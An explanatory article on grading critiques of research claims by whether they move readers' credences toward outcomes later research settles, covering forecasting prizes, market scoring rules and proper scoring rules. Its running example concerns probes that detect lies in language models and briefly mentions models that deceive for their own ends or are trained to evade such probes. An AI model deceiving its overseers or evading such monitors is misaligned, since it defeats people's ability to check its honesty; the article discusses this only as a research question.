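# Scoring critiques by whether they moved researchers' credences toward the answer that research later gave

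## What the method does and where the idea came from

Scoring by credence shift is a way of grading criticism of a research claim. A researcher writes down how probable the claim seems, reads the criticism, and writes down the probability again. Once later research settles whether the claim was true, the critic earns credit if the researcher moved toward the right answer and loses credit if the researcher moved away from it. The idea comes mostly from people who study forecasting and prediction markets (markets in which traders bet on future events, so prices act as probabilities). Parts of it have appeared repeatedly in arguments about AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

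Alignment researchers often have to judge criticism that nobody can yet check. For example, someone proposes a way to keep an AI system honest, and a colleague or another AI system writes two pages on why it will fail. The experiment that would settle the question may be a year away, or nobody may know how to run it. Meanwhile, the laboratory has to decide how seriously to take the criticism, and the most readily available evidence is that several experts changed their minds after reading it.

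In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for settling it, although people can still make progress by arguing. Because they had no answers to score against, they collected 951 critiques of short position texts, some of them on AI safety, and rated each critique by hand for how central the attacked point was, how well the attack succeeded, and whether the critique's own statements were correct. For short texts, a rating takes 5 to 15 minutes. It depends entirely on the rater's judgement, and no later event can overturn it. Scoring by shift relies on later events instead, but it covers fewer disputes because someone must first turn the disagreement into a claim that those events will settle.

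### The five steps

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. A critique is a text that argues against a claim or against the case made for it. The critic is the person or AI who wrote the critique, and the reader is the researcher whose credence the organisers record before and after reading it. The shift is the second credence minus the first. Resolution is the later decision, under a rule fixed in advance, on whether the claim was true.

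In an invented example, a team uses one family of models to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags lies. The claim is that the probe will reach 90% accuracy on a new family by the end of 2027, in a preregistered test (one whose design the team publishes before running it).

1. Record. The organisers fix the wording of the claim and the rule for resolving it, and the reader states a credence of 0.70.
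2. Expose. The reader reads a critique, which argues, say, that the new family represents falsehood differently and the probe will pick up the wrong signal.
3. Record again. The reader now states 0.45, a shift of −0.25.
4. Resolve. When the test result arrives, or the deadline passes without one, an adjudicator who took no part in the dispute applies the rule.
5. Score. The organisers grade both credences against the outcome with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which reporting one's true credence gives the best expected score. The score of the later credence minus the score of the earlier one is the gain.

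If the probe falls short of 90%, 0.45 was the better credence and the critique's gain is positive. If the probe succeeds, the same critique has a negative gain. A single outcome is weak evidence of a critic's skill. A reader at 0.45 still thinks the probe has almost an even chance of succeeding, so a sensible critique will often get a negative gain. Distinguishing good critics from lucky ones requires scoring them on many claims.

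The method waits for an outcome because a critique can move readers through rhetoric, authority or length rather than by being right (the persuasion confound). A large shift alone doesn't show which happened. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a position text claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A short critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken, though it sounds decisive, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The moral content comes in with the assertion that the beliefs are true. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from Anthropic, gave the critique 0.9 out of 1 overall, while three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. A rival critique that correctly located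 the moral content received between 0.95 and 1.

The confound also works in the other direction. A correct critique may not shift readers' credences if it is badly written or comes from someone they have no reason to trust, and its gain is then zero whatever the outcome. The score therefore depends on how readers receive a critique as well as on the critique itself. This makes it a poor measure of who was right, though arguably the right measure for a laboratory that wants its researchers to end up with better beliefs.

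### Markets and wagers

Several people had designed ways to pay someone for changing others' minds before anyone applied the idea to critiques of alignment work. In *Deliberating with Prediction Markets*, the law professor Michael Abramowicz describes a "deliberative market", meant to give traders a reason to publish what they know. A trader's profit depends on the market's forecast some time after the trader's own prediction, not on how the event turns out, so traders earn money only if they persuade others by then.

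Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) also proposes betting on what someone will believe. Alice and Bob disagree about the minimum wage, and Judy, whose opinion both care about, lacks the time and background to hear them out. She offers them a bet on which of them would convince her, settled by her own verdict with no outside check. If either declines, she has her answer without hearing the arguments. If each is confident enough to stake two dollars against one, Judy can take the other side of both bets and make a sure profit, which pays for her time in hearing the arguments. Alice and Bob can bet in the same way on any sub-claim, so Judy can referee a dispute too large for her to follow as a whole. Christiano had in mind the supervision of very intelligent machines, where human time is scarce. One commenter worried that the two experts might cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano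 answered that the scheme works if one of the experts argues for the truth, and that one has to rely on some experts wanting to do so.

The economist Robin Hanson came closer to the five steps with a proposal for discussion contests. He wanted to find people who inform an audience rather than sway it. The organisers choose a topic that will later have an objective measure of truth, and open a betting market on it. The audience trades while one speaker at a time holds the stage. A formula scores how informative the market prices are at any moment, and each speaker gets credit for the information added during their turn. Turns have to be fairly long, because listeners may need a while to see what a remark implies and trade on it. Speakers could compete in pairs with equal time, or the organisers could auction the stage to whoever bids most per second, then pay that speaker in proportion to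 the information added. Investors could back speakers they thought undervalued.

Commenters quickly pointed out that traders who want a profit will trade on what they expect other traders to do, and the speaker is the obvious signal for everyone to follow. A speaker could then earn money by stirring up fear or greed, and two speakers could collude to push the price one way and then back, both getting paid for creating only volatility. The defence in the same discussion was that the market price is still the best available estimate of what it is reasonable to believe. One commenter suggested rewarding speakers only for price changes that turn out to be in the right direction.

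The remedy, rewarding moves that later prove right, matters more than its brief mention suggests. Hanson's measure does not reward every movement, because a speaker who moves a confident price back toward even odds has removed information, on most ways of counting it. In the probe example, the critique takes the reader from 0.70 to 0.45, or from moderate confidence to nearly even odds. If a market had made the same move, the critic would have lost credit that day, even if the probe later failed badly. With the remedy, the critic would gain credit if the probe failed. A discussion contest with this remedy contains all five steps, with a market price in place of one reader's credence.

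### A button, and a suggestion about prestige

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions, built a small working part of this method. In August 2024 it introduced a "Changed my mind" button for comments, according to an entry in *christian's Quick takes*, a thread of Metaculus news begun in 2023. A forecaster who has learned something from a comment can click the button and, on yes-or-no questions, immediately revise the forecast. The site has nearly everything needed to calculate a gain, because it keeps forecasts and eventually resolves its questions. The announcement, though, presents the button as a way to tell other forecasters that their comments were valuable, and a persuasive but mistaken comment can receive as many clicks as a sound one.

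Jared Peterson, who researches expertise and decision-making, complained that forecasting sites celebrate accurate forecasters while decision-makers rely on explanations. Peterson proposed replacing the upvote on each comment with a button for updating one's forecast. Commenters would gain prestige for convincing arguments, and more if their arguments on balance led people to better forecasts. Peterson also imagined a widget at the beginning and end of articles elsewhere on the web, which would in effect record readers' credences before and after reading, and a separate reward for people who are good at finding arguments worth updating on. Peterson expected people to game the system and gave no formula. Peterson's distinction between convincing people and improving their forecasts is still the clearest early statement of the method's purpose.

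### The two worldview prizes

The Future Fund, a charitable fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered the largest sums. In September 2022 it announced prizes for work that changed its assumptions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour. *Change Their Minds, Win Money* (*Daily Nous*, 2022) pointed out that philosophy already had prizes for changing minds. This competition was new in the size of its prizes and in requiring entrants to move the judges' credences. The credences in question were those of Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition and published them as fair betting odds.

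| Proposition | Credence | $500,000 for a move to | $1.5 million for a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it ends humanity or drastically curtails its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The fund also offered smaller prizes, including $200,000 for a critique it came to regard as canonical, even if that critique moved no credence past a threshold. The fund kept the final decision and did not promise to read every entry. A panel of superforecasters (people with proven records on shorter-term questions) would review a subset of well-received entries, and could recommend an award of $200,000 or more where the fund had wrongly refused one of the large prizes. This review guards against stubborn judges, but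 much less against a wrong argument that convinces everybody. An essay that persuaded the fund to lower its probability of AGI by 2043 to 2% would have earned its author $1.5 million long before anyone could tell from the outcome whether the essay was right.

Commenters on the announcement found other faults in the thresholds. Two good essays that move credences in opposite directions cancel out, and neither author gets paid. An author with evidence on both sides has a reason to publish only one side. One commenter proposed paying a fixed sum per bit of information, so that every shift earned something. Another replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold has perhaps a hundredth of the value for decisions. None of this was tested. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the Future Fund team resigned, and Beckstead added a note that payment now seemed very unlikely.

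Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the idea on a smaller scale. It called its AI Worldviews Contest the spiritual successor to the Future Fund's, set aside $225,000 for six winners, and hoped to draw out essays that people had already begun for the earlier prize (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It dropped the Future Fund's list of prizes for particular credences and instead rewarded the essays that best informed a panel of judges. An essay could do that by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of the judge's probability distribution.

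Schukraft (2023) reported in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years and another arguing that human evolution gives no evidence for a sudden, dangerous jump in AI abilities. Schukraft gave no before-and-after credences. The judges did not endorse every conclusion they rewarded, and they liked some entries for arguing clearly for views they rejected. Replying to readers under the announcement, the organiser wrote that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The contest was meant to find considerations that could change the funder's mind, but it ended up rewarding good opposing arguments, a different goal that may well be worth the $225,000 in prizes.

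### How far anyone has got

Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose work comes nearest to the full procedure. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month exercise in 2022 in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and argued over them. The organisers designed the incentives to favour accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second aim is effectively what this method measures. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions now have outcomes. But the headline results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compare groups of people and do not grade individual rationales by how they changed readers' forecasts. Superforecasters and experts did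 about equally well, and both underestimated AI progress.

In a follow-up on AI risk alone in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The institute reports in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the worried group's median credence in an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their shifts to arguments made during the project.

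| Attempt | Record | Expose | Record again | Resolve | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowicz's market (design) | yes | yes | yes | no | persuasion only |
| Christiano's wagers (design) | bets instead | if the judge hears the case | judge's verdict | no | verdict only |
| Hanson's contests (design) | market price | yes | market price | yes, for traders | information in prices |
| Metaculus button | yes | yes | yes | yes | counts clicks |
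| Peterson's proposal (design) | yes | yes | yes | implied | implied, no formula |
| Future Fund prize | yes | cut short | no | no | no |
| Open Philanthropy contest | no figures published | yes | no figures published | no | judges' choice |
| Persuasion tournament | yes | group discussion | yes | 38 of 172 questions | forecasters and groups |
| Adversarial collaboration | yes | group discussion | yes | mostly in 2030 | not yet |

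As of December 2026, no published programme appears to have taken disputes about alignment through all five steps and given each critique a score. The adversarial collaboration could supply part of such a programme after the fact, because it has forecasts from before and after the debate and most of its questions resolve in 2030. It would be hard to credit particular critics, though, because each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours over eight weeks on background reading, online discussion and video calls, and a change in credence over that period can't be traced to a single text.

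## Writing the question and recording the credences

Nobody can score a credence in the claim that "probes for lying will not generalise", because two people could agree about every experimental result and still disagree about whether the claim is true. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommends the clairvoyance test, which it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future perfectly could say definitively whether the event happened. The claim about probes fails because it doesn't specify what "probe", "lying" and "generalise" mean.

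### From a dispute to a question

Researchers build probes in several ways. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) includes logistic regression, a standard classifier that turns a weighted sum of a model's internal values into a probability of deception. In another design, researchers ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in the answer "No" and classify the model's internal activity at that point. The paper also trains a new probe on half of each test dataset and scores it on the other half, to estimate the best result a probe could reach on that dataset. A team could use this last method on a new model family and report a good score without transferring anything from the old one.

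The question also needs to define "lying". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general-purpose probe improved AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one.) If the question doesn't name the type of lie, each side can later point to the type that supports its position.

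A probe's weights apply to one model's internal values and can't simply be copied to another family, which may have a different number of values in a different arrangement. "Generalise" could therefore mean that the team fits a translation between the two models, or that it trains the same kind of probe again on the new family, which is a much easier test. The accuracy figure also needs a condition, because a probe that never flags anything scores 90% if nine in ten of the test responses are honest.

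With these choices made, the question might read:

> Will the team's lie-detecting probe, trained on model family A, correctly classify at least 90% of responses from a model in family B, in a preregistered test published by 31 December 2027 (23:59 UTC)?

| Term | Fine print |
|---|---|
| Probe | A logistic regression whose weights and cut-off the team fixes before the test. The team may fit a translation between the families on ordinary text, but may not use labelled lies from family B. |
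| Lie | A false answer, given under an instruction to deceive, to a question that the model answers correctly when asked plainly. |
| Correctly | The unrounded share of responses that the probe labels correctly, on equal numbers of lies and honest answers. |
| Source | The first published report of a test that meets these conditions. |
| Ambiguous results | If the report gives several accuracies, the one that the team registered as its main result counts. If no qualifying report appears by the deadline, the organisers annul the question and nobody gets a score. The adjudicator settles anything else. |

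The rule about a missing report guards against what *Best practices for question writing* calls "trivial pathways", where something unrelated to the dispute decides the outcome. One of its examples is a question about when an AI agent will reach superhuman play at Angry Birds. Few people seemed interested in the yearly competition, so the answer depended mostly on whether anyone with money and skill would try. If a missing report counted as a failure in the probe example, the reader's 0.70 would combine an opinion of the probe with a guess about the team's funding, and a critic could receive a positive gain because a grant ran out.

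Annulling a question avoids that but wastes the records collected for it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8% and estimate a rate of about 4% for questions that their own AI system wrote. An expert who resolved 100 of the AI-written questions by hand annulled three, all because the data source was unavailable. In one case a US government shutdown had halted data collection. Questions about experiments that may never take place will probably be annulled more often.

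Ambiguity can also stay unnoticed for years. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what counted as "regularly" or as a restaurant, and the bet needed an arbiter.

Even the good wording covers only a small part of the original dispute. Someone who said that probes won't generalise may have been thinking of models that deceive for their own ends, or of models trained to evade probes, and the test includes neither. A pass also doesn't show why the probe succeeded. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe on a small Qwen model that separated lies from honest answers perfectly across geography, science and history after training on only one of the three. But every lie came from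 the same role-play template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise that template. If the test on family B used the same templates, the probe might score 95%. The critic who predicted that it would pick up the wrong signal would then get a negative gain despite being right about the mechanism.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance, and recommends a portfolio of questions. Metaculus similarly suggests replacing a question that fails the clairvoyance test with several specific ones. For the probe, a second question could require honest and lying prompts of the same form, and a third could use a model trained to hide its lies. The reader would give credences for all three before and after the critique. The form would be longer, but the questions would match what people were arguing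 about much better.

### The record

In the example, the team argues that its probe already works on several models in family A, and that other families should represent falsehood similarly because they learn from similar text. The reader gives one credence that the claim is true and another that this argument is sound, meaning its premises are true and support the claim as strongly as the team thinks.

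| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question version | Version 1.0, fixed 11 January 2027 |
| Credence before | Claim 0.70, argument 0.60 (12 January, 09:10 UTC) |
| Exact critique text | Stored copy of the two-page critique, critic's name removed (opened 09:15) |
| Credence immediately after | Claim 0.45, argument 0.10 (09:40) |
| Credence some weeks later | Claim 0.55, argument 0.30 (9 February, 10:00) |
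| Stated reason for the shift | "All the evidence comes from one family, and the new one may represent falsehood differently." |
| Other evidence seen meanwhile | None before 09:40 on 12 January. On 27 January, a talk reporting a successful translation between two other families. |

The version number is recorded because people improve questions after others have begun to answer them. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to an open question and typically notes any that it makes. If the organisers tightened the definition of a lie between 09:10 and 09:40, the reader's 0.70 and 0.45 would be answers to different questions. The critique needs a version number too, since a critic may correct a paragraph after the first few readers have seen it. For an AI critic, the organisers should also store the model version and the prompt.

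The reader has to record the first credence before seeing the critique, because afterwards they can only reconstruct it. A reader who moved from 0.70 to 0.45 but remembers starting at 0.60 will report a shift of −0.15 instead of −0.25, which changes the gain. It is safer to record the credence before the reader even learns who wrote the critique, because hearing that a respected colleague has written two pages against the probe might be enough to lower it.

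The second credence is needed because a critique usually attacks an argument, and a claim can be true even if the argument for it is bad. Suppose the reader thinks that the probe has a 0.9 chance of passing if the argument is sound and a 0.4 chance if it isn't. With *s* as the credence in the argument, the laws of probability give

credence in the claim = 0.9 × *s* + 0.4 × (1 − *s*).

At *s* = 0.60 this comes to 0.70, and at *s* = 0.10 it comes to 0.45. The reader now thinks the argument is very probably unsound, yet their credence in the claim has fallen only 25 points, and it could never have fallen below 0.40 by this route. Anyone who saw only the credence in the claim might think the critique had half convinced the reader. If the reader's two numbers don't fit the formula, the critique probably also changed their mind about something besides the team's argument, and their stated reason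 may show what. No test result will settle whether the argument was sound, so the gain is calculated only from the credence in the claim.

A credence recorded 25 minutes after the reader opened the critique is recorded while the phrasing is fresh and before anybody has replied to it. Some of the effect may be gone in a month, because the reader has forgotten a vivid sentence or a colleague has pointed out a mistake. The effect of an objection that the reader has checked and still accepts is more likely to last. In the example, 15 of the 25 points remain after four weeks. The organisers can calculate one gain from the immediate credence and another from the delayed one. A critic who produces good gains only in the immediate credence is not much use to a laboratory that makes its decisions weeks later. But the delayed credence also reflects whatever else the reader has learned, which in the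 example includes the talk on 27 January, so the organisers need a comparison group to isolate the critique's effect.

### How much of a shift is noise

Some of the difference between a reader's two credences would have appeared even if they had read nothing in between. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in their review, *Noise in Cognition*, that people's judgements of the probability of the same event vary from one occasion to the next without any new information. In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues asked participants each question three times. In one experiment the questions concerned future events, such as an early general election in the UK. The answers varied most near the middle of the scale and least near 0 and 1. The line that Sundh and colleagues fitted to this experiment's data implies that a person's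 repeated answers to a question have a standard deviation of about 0.16 when they average 0.70, and about 0.04 when they average 0.95.

A shift is noisier than a single answer because it includes the errors in both answers. If those errors are independent, the standard deviation of the shift at 0.70 is about 0.16 × √2, or 0.23. A 5-point shift is about a fifth of that, and the 25-point shift in the example is only slightly larger than one standard deviation. By the usual 95% standard, a single reader's credence would have to move about 45 points before we could rule out noise.

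Researchers may be no steadier about their own field than those participants, who were answering long series of similar questions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, a median of 23 days apart, without warning them that they would see it again. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the 0–10 scale, one person's rating had to change by more than about 4.4 points to count with confidence as a real change of view. The researchers were rating quality, not giving probabilities, but the noise takes up a similar share of the scale.

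de Bresser (2016), in *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations*, compared the answers that people in a Dutch panel gave in two surveys, usually a week or so apart, about their chances of living to a given age. The correlations were between 0.5 and 0.7, and only about 20% of the answers were identical. To make 70–80% of the pairs compatible, one has to assume that each answer could be off by 10 points in either direction. Part of the mismatch comes from the surveys' different scales, since one accepted any whole percentage and the other only the numbers 0 to 10. Real changes of mind probably explain little of it, because people whose reported health was the same in both surveys were no more consistent.

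In *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments* (1993), by contrast, subjects were reliable on every measure and with all three methods of asking, though their probabilities fell slightly during the experiment as they became less overconfident. The large noise estimates probably also overstate the noise in the immediate measurement, because a reader who wrote 0.70 half an hour ago remembers it and adjusts from there. They better reflect the noise in the delayed measurement.

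The practical way to detect a 5-point shift is therefore to use many readers. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, found that shifts in the general level of repeated answers had no consistent direction, and errors of that kind mostly cancel in an average. With a standard deviation of 0.23, about 85 readers of the same critique are needed for an average shift of 5 points to be twice its standard error. For an average shift of 25 points, four readers are enough. Organisers with only a few readers could ask for the first credence twice, some days apart, before anyone sees the critique, which would at least show how much each reader wavers.

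Rounding adds another error. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found that 49% of 888,328 forecasts of world events were multiples of 0.10 and another 25% were other multiples of 0.05. A reader who rounds to the nearest 0.10 will report no change when their credence moves from 0.70 to 0.66, but a fall of 0.10 when it moves from 0.66 to 0.64.

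The form should accept any whole percentage, and finer values near 0% and 100%. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* found seven-point rating scales just as reliable as a 0–100 scale, but a coarse scale can be reliable and still lose information. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts to three levels, the mean squared error rose by about 12% on average, and for the best forecasters it more than tripled. A form that accepted only whole percentages would have missed the sceptics' tiny shift in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

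The ends of the scale also limit how far a reader can move. A critique can lower the credence of a reader who starts at 0.05 by at most 0.05. The limits may also affect the direction of movement. Epstein's master's thesis, *The Geometry of Belief Change* (2025), reanalysed three surveys that asked people the same questions twice, with more than 70,000 pairs of answers. Second answers tended to move away from the nearer end of the scale, and they moved further when the first answer was closer to that end. Epstein argues that random error and regression to the mean don't fully explain this pattern.

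If credences in research claims behave the same way, the drift favours critics. People mostly write critiques of claims that their readers find likely, and a reader who starts at 0.70 would tend to drift downwards, the direction the critique pushes. Recruiting more readers would not remove this error, because it affects them all in the same direction. The organisers would have to measure the drift in readers who gave two credences without seeing the critique, then subtract it.

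## Computing the score of a shift

When the test result arrives, the organisers of the probe example have two credences, 0.70 and 0.45, and an outcome. If the score is the number of points the reader moved towards the outcome (+25 if the probe failed, −25 if it passed), a reader who leans even slightly towards "no" scores best on average by claiming to be certain. Suppose the reader sincerely believes 0.45 after the critique. Reporting 0.45 gives a 55% chance of +25 and a 45% chance of −25, an average of 2.5 points. Reporting 0 gives the same chances of +70 and −70, an average of 7 points.

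Counting points is the same as using the linear score, which is the probability a person gave to whatever happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, grant that this score is intuitively appealing but show that it encourages overstatement. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. She scores 0.54 on average if she reports those beliefs and 0.70 if she says sun is certain.

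### Log and Brier scores

A proper scoring rule removes the temptation to exaggerate, because only the honest report has the best expected score. The two most common proper rules, for a reported credence *p*, are these:

| Rule | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | ln *p* | ln(1 − *p*) |
| Brier | −(1 − *p*)² | −*p*² |

Both rules give 0 to a perfect forecast and a negative number to any other. They date from the early 1950s, and according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed them into a systematic way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s. Many authors sum the Brier penalty over both possible outcomes, which doubles it.

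A few lines of algebra show that the Brier score is proper. Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −*q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The reported credence *p* affects only the last term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and negative otherwise. Under the log rule, the expected score is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the expected score again peaks at the honest report, *p* = *q*.

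This can also be seen geometrically. An honest person's expected score, plotted against their belief, forms a U-shaped curve that is highest at 0 and 1. Someone who reports *p* while believing something else gets an expected score on the straight line that touches the curve at *p*, and that line lies below the curve everywhere else. Neyman explains that every proper rule comes from such a curve.

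All this assumes that the reader cares only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, imagines a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented hall, depending on the forecast. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. A payment can cancel that reason, but only if the mayor knows how much the forecaster stands to gain. A reader whose own project competes with the probe for money is in the same position as the forecaster, and the easiest solution is to find another reader.

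### The gain

With *S* for the score under either rule, the critique's gain is

gain = *S*(credence after) − *S*(credence before).

This is the payment formula of a market scoring rule, a betting market that Robin Hanson designed around a single public estimate. In his *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), anyone who replaces the current estimate receives the score of the new one and pays the score of the old one. Traders can expect a profit from honestly correcting the estimate and get nothing for leaving it alone. With critiques, the researcher changes the estimate and the critic gets the credit. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism with that division of roles, in which an expert's reward depends on how much their report improves the log score of a supervisor's prediction.

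| | Probe fails | Probe passes |
|---|---|---|
| Log score at 0.70 | ln 0.30 = −1.204 | ln 0.70 = −0.357 |
| Log score at 0.45 | ln 0.55 = −0.598 | ln 0.45 = −0.799 |
| Log gain | +0.606 | −0.442 |
| Brier score at 0.70 | −0.4900 | −0.0900 |
| Brier score at 0.45 | −0.2025 | −0.3025 |
| Brier gain | +0.2875 | −0.2125 |

Organisers should use the gain to score the critic, not to reward the reader. A reader who earns credit for improving has a reason to state a foolish first credence and then correct it. Scoring the reader's two credences separately and adding the results removes that incentive. Hanson's traders can't do this as easily, because the estimate they replace is usually someone else's.

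Log gains add up over a sequence of shifts. Suppose the probe's developers answer the critique and the reader moves from 0.45 back up to 0.55. If the probe then fails, the reply has a log gain of ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201, and the total for the exchange is +0.606 − 0.201 = +0.405. A direct move from 0.70 to 0.55 would have given the same total, ln(0.45/0.30), because the intermediate credence cancels. Hanson uses this property to show that the cost of sponsoring a market depends only on the first and last estimates, however many people trade. It also means that a critic can't increase the total by publishing one critique in five instalments.

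The order in which critics speak does affect how the total is divided among them. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a prior probability of 2% and each person receives an independent signal that is right 80% of the time. Under the Brier rule, the third report has the largest expected gain. One favourable signal raises the estimate only to about 8%, a second to 25% and a third to 57%. Similarly, the first sound objection to a widely believed claim may take readers from 98% to 92% and earn its critic little, while someone who later makes an equally strong point gets most of the credit.

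Different starting credences cause a similar problem when critics have different readers. The first reader's fall from 0.70 to 0.45 divides their odds by about 2.9. A reader who starts at 0.95 and divides their odds by the same factor falls only to 0.87. If the probe fails, the critic's log gain is larger from the second reader than from the first (0.96 against 0.606), but the Brier gain is smaller (0.15 against 0.2875). Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to the same set of situations.

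Dividing each gain by the largest possible gain, to correct for this, can reward readers for misreporting their credences. Forecasters call the result a skill score, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. In the probe example, starting from 0.70, the largest possible Brier gain is 0.49 if the probe fails and only 0.09 if it passes. After dividing by these, a reader who believes 0.45 gets the best expected result by reporting 0.82, which is higher than where they started. The distortion fades if the organisers total the actual gains and the largest possible gains over many questions before dividing.

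### What the reader expects

Before the test, the reader can work out the critique's expected gain. At a credence of 0.45, the expected Brier gain is 0.55 × 0.2875 − 0.45 × 0.2125 = 0.0625. This is exactly 0.25², the square of the shift, and the algebra above explains why. For someone who now believes *a*, reporting the old credence *b* instead of *a* costs (*a* − *b*)² on average. Under the log rule the expected gain is

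*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)),

which comes to 0.135. Statisticians call such a quantity a divergence. In the geometric picture it is the gap, at the new belief, between the curve and the line that touches it at the old belief.

The line never rises above the curve, so the expected gain is never negative. Every reader who has changed their mind will therefore think the critique improved their credence, including a reader who fell for the mistaken objection about Aunt Dahlia. This is why asking readers whether a critique helped them can't expose a persuasive error. Before the shift, they would have been just as biased in the other direction. By the original credence of 0.70, the same shift has an expected Brier gain of −0.0625, and only the outcome can decide between the two assessments.

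If a proportion *f* of claims like this one come true, the average Brier gain from a shift from 0.70 to 0.45 is (*f* − 0.70)² − (*f* − 0.45)², which is positive if *f* is below the midpoint, 0.575. At *f* = 0.60, lowering the reader's credence was right, but the average gain is −0.0125 because the credence fell too far. Once enough claims have resolved, the organisers can detect such overshooting by comparing a critic's total Brier gain with the sum of the squared shifts. That sum is the total gain the readers themselves expected, so a total well below it suggests that the critic's work convinces people more than it should.

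### Choosing between the rules

The two rules give weight to different decisions. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) ask in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* what a piece of news is worth to someone who has to act on it. Suppose a laboratory gains 0.40 by deploying a working probe and loses 0.60 by deploying a failing one. It should then deploy if its credence that the probe works is above 0.60. A move from 0.70 to 0.62 is worth nothing, because the laboratory deploys anyway. A move from 0.70 to 0.45 reverses the decision and, by the new credence, saves the laboratory 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.15.

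People who score critiques usually don't know which decisions will depend on them, so they have to average over possible thresholds. Frankel and Kamenica show that giving every threshold equal weight produces the Brier rule's divergence. Weighting a threshold *r* by 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)) produces the log rule's divergence, so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.50. They also prove that the plain distance between the old belief and the new one doesn't measure the value of news for any decision problem, which is another reason not to score a shift by counting points.

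| Shift | Claim proves | Log gain | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.45 | false | +0.606 | +0.288 |
| 0.99 to 0.90 | false | +2.303 | +0.170 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | true | −2.303 | −0.018 |
| 0.02 to 0.01 | true | −0.693 | −0.020 |

The log rule is better when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, as it does for the probability of a catastrophe. Under the Brier rule, a critic who wrongly talks a reader down from 1% to 0.1% loses almost nothing. But the log rule works poorly for readers who haven't thought hard about small probabilities. The one-point shift in the last row of the table could be noise, yet it changes the log score more than the 25-point shift in the first row does.

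Credences of exactly 0 or 1 cause even worse problems under the log rule. If a reader moves from 1.00 to 0.99 and the claim proves false, the critic gets an infinite gain. If a reader reports 0 both times and the claim proves true, the gain is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Organisers who use the log rule therefore need to set limits on credences in advance, such as 0.001 and 0.999.

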